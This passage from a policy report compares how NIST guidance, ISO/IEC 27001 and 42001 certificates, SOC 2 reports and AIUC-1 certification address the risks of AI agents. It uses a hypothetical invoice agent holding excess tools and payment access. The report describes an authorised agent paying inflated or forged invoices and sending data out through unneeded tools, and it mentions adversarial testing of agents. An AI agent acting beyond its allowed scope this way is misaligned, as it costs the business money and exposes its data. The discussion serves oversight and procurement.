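Incident response is a practical test of whether adapting existing standards is enough. US federal law largely defines a security incident as harm to information or systems without lawful authority, or a breach of security rules. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. If the invoice agent pays an inflated invoice that a manager approved, the company loses money but may have no incident to report. NIST now plans to revise its incident guidance, SP 800-61. MeriTalk reports that one part would cover cyberattacks involving AI and that a possible second part would add new material on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

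Access controls also don't ensure that an agent is reliable. Researchers at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, argue that unreliable behaviour is a security vulnerability even when nobody is attacking. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the Princeton comment puts the reliability that critical infrastructure needs at 99.9% to 99.999%. An invoice agent isn't critical infrastructure, but it shows how much the choice of target matters. An agent that handles 12,500 invoices a year would get about a dozen wrong each year at 99.9%, and one every eight years at 99.999%. SP 800-53 has controls on testing but doesn't set a reliability figure.

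The evidence favours adapting the existing standards and adding a few requirements where the table shows gaps, above all for chains of delegation, accumulated use and harm by authorised agents. A separate framework would repeat much of AC-6 and CM-7. Relying only on interpretation of the existing standards would let a company meet them even if its agent logs in with a clerk's account.

Even voluntary standards can become hard to avoid. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a NIST standard as a measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to include it in their terms. They see agent identity as a particular risk for competition, because several companies want NIST to adopt their own designs, and rivals would then have to follow the one it chose. ACT, an association of app developers, warned that guidance written with huge cloud companies in mind could shut out small companies.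 A manufacturer with one invoice agent might face the same problem if its insurer asked for a monitoring centre that only a bank could afford.

### What an ISO certificate or a SOC 2 report shows

When choosing a vendor, the manufacturer is more likely to receive an ISO certificate or a SOC 2 report than an assessment against SP 800-53. The manufacturer may also have to provide a certificate or report to its own customers.

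ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company that follows it identifies its risks, assigns responsibility for them, chooses safeguards and regularly checks whether they work. An outside body can then certify the company, usually for three years with a shorter audit each year. The standard includes a list of 93 controls, among them limits on access rights, but the company decides which ones it needs based on its risks and justifies leaving out the others. The certificate has a stated scope, which might cover only one office or product.

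ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. A certified company has policies for its AI systems, people responsible for those systems, and a process for assessing their effects. Several of the comments to NIST cited the standard. An auditor who followed the invoice agent through this process might well ask why it could delete emails. The certificate confirms that the company has a working management process, but that process could approve an agent with far too much access if the people running it misjudged the risk.

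SOC 2 is a report by an independent accountant on a service provider's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. Every report covers security, while availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy are optional. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and describes the accountant's tests and results.

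| Document | What it shows | What it leaves open about the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The company manages security risks within the stated scope | Whether the agent is in scope, and which tools it has |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has a process for managing its AI systems | Whether anything outside the model enforces the agent's limits |
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | The provider had suitably designed controls on one date | Whether those controls worked afterwards |
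| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The controls worked in the cases the accountant tested during the period | What the customer's own credential allows |

Suppose the vendor of the payments module sends the manufacturer a SOC 2 Type 2 report for the first half of 2026. The accountant picked 25 of the vendor's employees and confirmed that each had suitable access to customer data, and that the vendor had promptly closed the accounts of those who left. These checks are useful because a careless employee at the vendor could expose the manufacturer's bank details. But they did not cover the invoice agent, which can still use the manufacturer's own credential to pay any amount to any account.

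The report may state that this is the customer's responsibility. SOC 2 reports commonly list controls that customers must operate themselves, such as granting and removing access. The reports may also exclude the vendor's own suppliers, possibly including the AI company that runs the model. These lists of controls and exclusions are often the most useful part of the report for someone deploying an agent. The manufacturer should check each item against its own settings and ask for a separate report on any excluded company that handles its data.

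An ISO certificate is usually a single page, so it gives a reader less information. The manufacturer can ask for the vendor's statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor chose and its reasons. If that statement omits controls on privileged access, or the certificate's scope omits the payments module, the certificate is poor evidence for this purchase.

Neither kind of document measures over-privilege. An auditor reviewing access checks whether the right person approved it and whether someone reviewed it again on schedule. The manufacturer's finance director could approve the agent's 16 tools every quarter and have a perfect approval record. Someone has to compare the permissions with the task to find the 13 tools that this week's payments don't need.

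### Certification written for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines standards for agents with insurance, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to fill this gap. Its requirements cover security, safety, reliability, privacy and accountability, and include limits on the systems an agent can reach and on unsafe tool calls. To get a certificate, a company goes through an audit and has outsiders test its agent. The testing continues while the certificate is valid.

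This addresses permissions much more directly than an ISO certificate does. A tester can give the agent a forged invoice and see whether it sends a payment. Repeated tests also suit a product whose model and tools may change several times a year. A manufacturer choosing between two similar invoice agents would have good reason to prefer the one that had passed.

However, the result applies only to the configuration the testers examined. A vendor would probably have its agent tested with a sensible set of tools and a sample bank account. The manufacturer then connects its own mailbox, file store and accounting system, adds a web module, and turns everything on. The installed agent can now send data to a stranger by email or through the web module, which the tested agent may have had no way to do. The certificate is still valid for the product, but it no longer describes the risk well.

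Whether an agent passes also depends on how hard the testers tried. CAISI's purpose-built attacks showed that two certifiers could test the same agent and publish very different scores, so a buyer should ask who designed the attacks, how many times the testers repeated each one, and whether they knew which defences the agent had.

The business model creates conflicting incentives. An insurer that pays for agents' mistakes has a reason to find them before it writes a policy. But a company that sells a standard also wants many customers to pass, and Mallah would probably object that the company benefits if agents are widely used. Published results from independent testers would help, especially if they included the agents that failed.

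The manufacturer can itself arrange the most informative test of the invoice agent. Its auditor could export the agent's current permissions from the gateway, the accounting software and the bank, and compare them with the written policy. The auditor could then use a copy of the agent's credential to attempt a small payment to an account that isn't on file. If the bank accepts it, the manufacturer has found a problem that it would not have learned about from any vendor's certificate.
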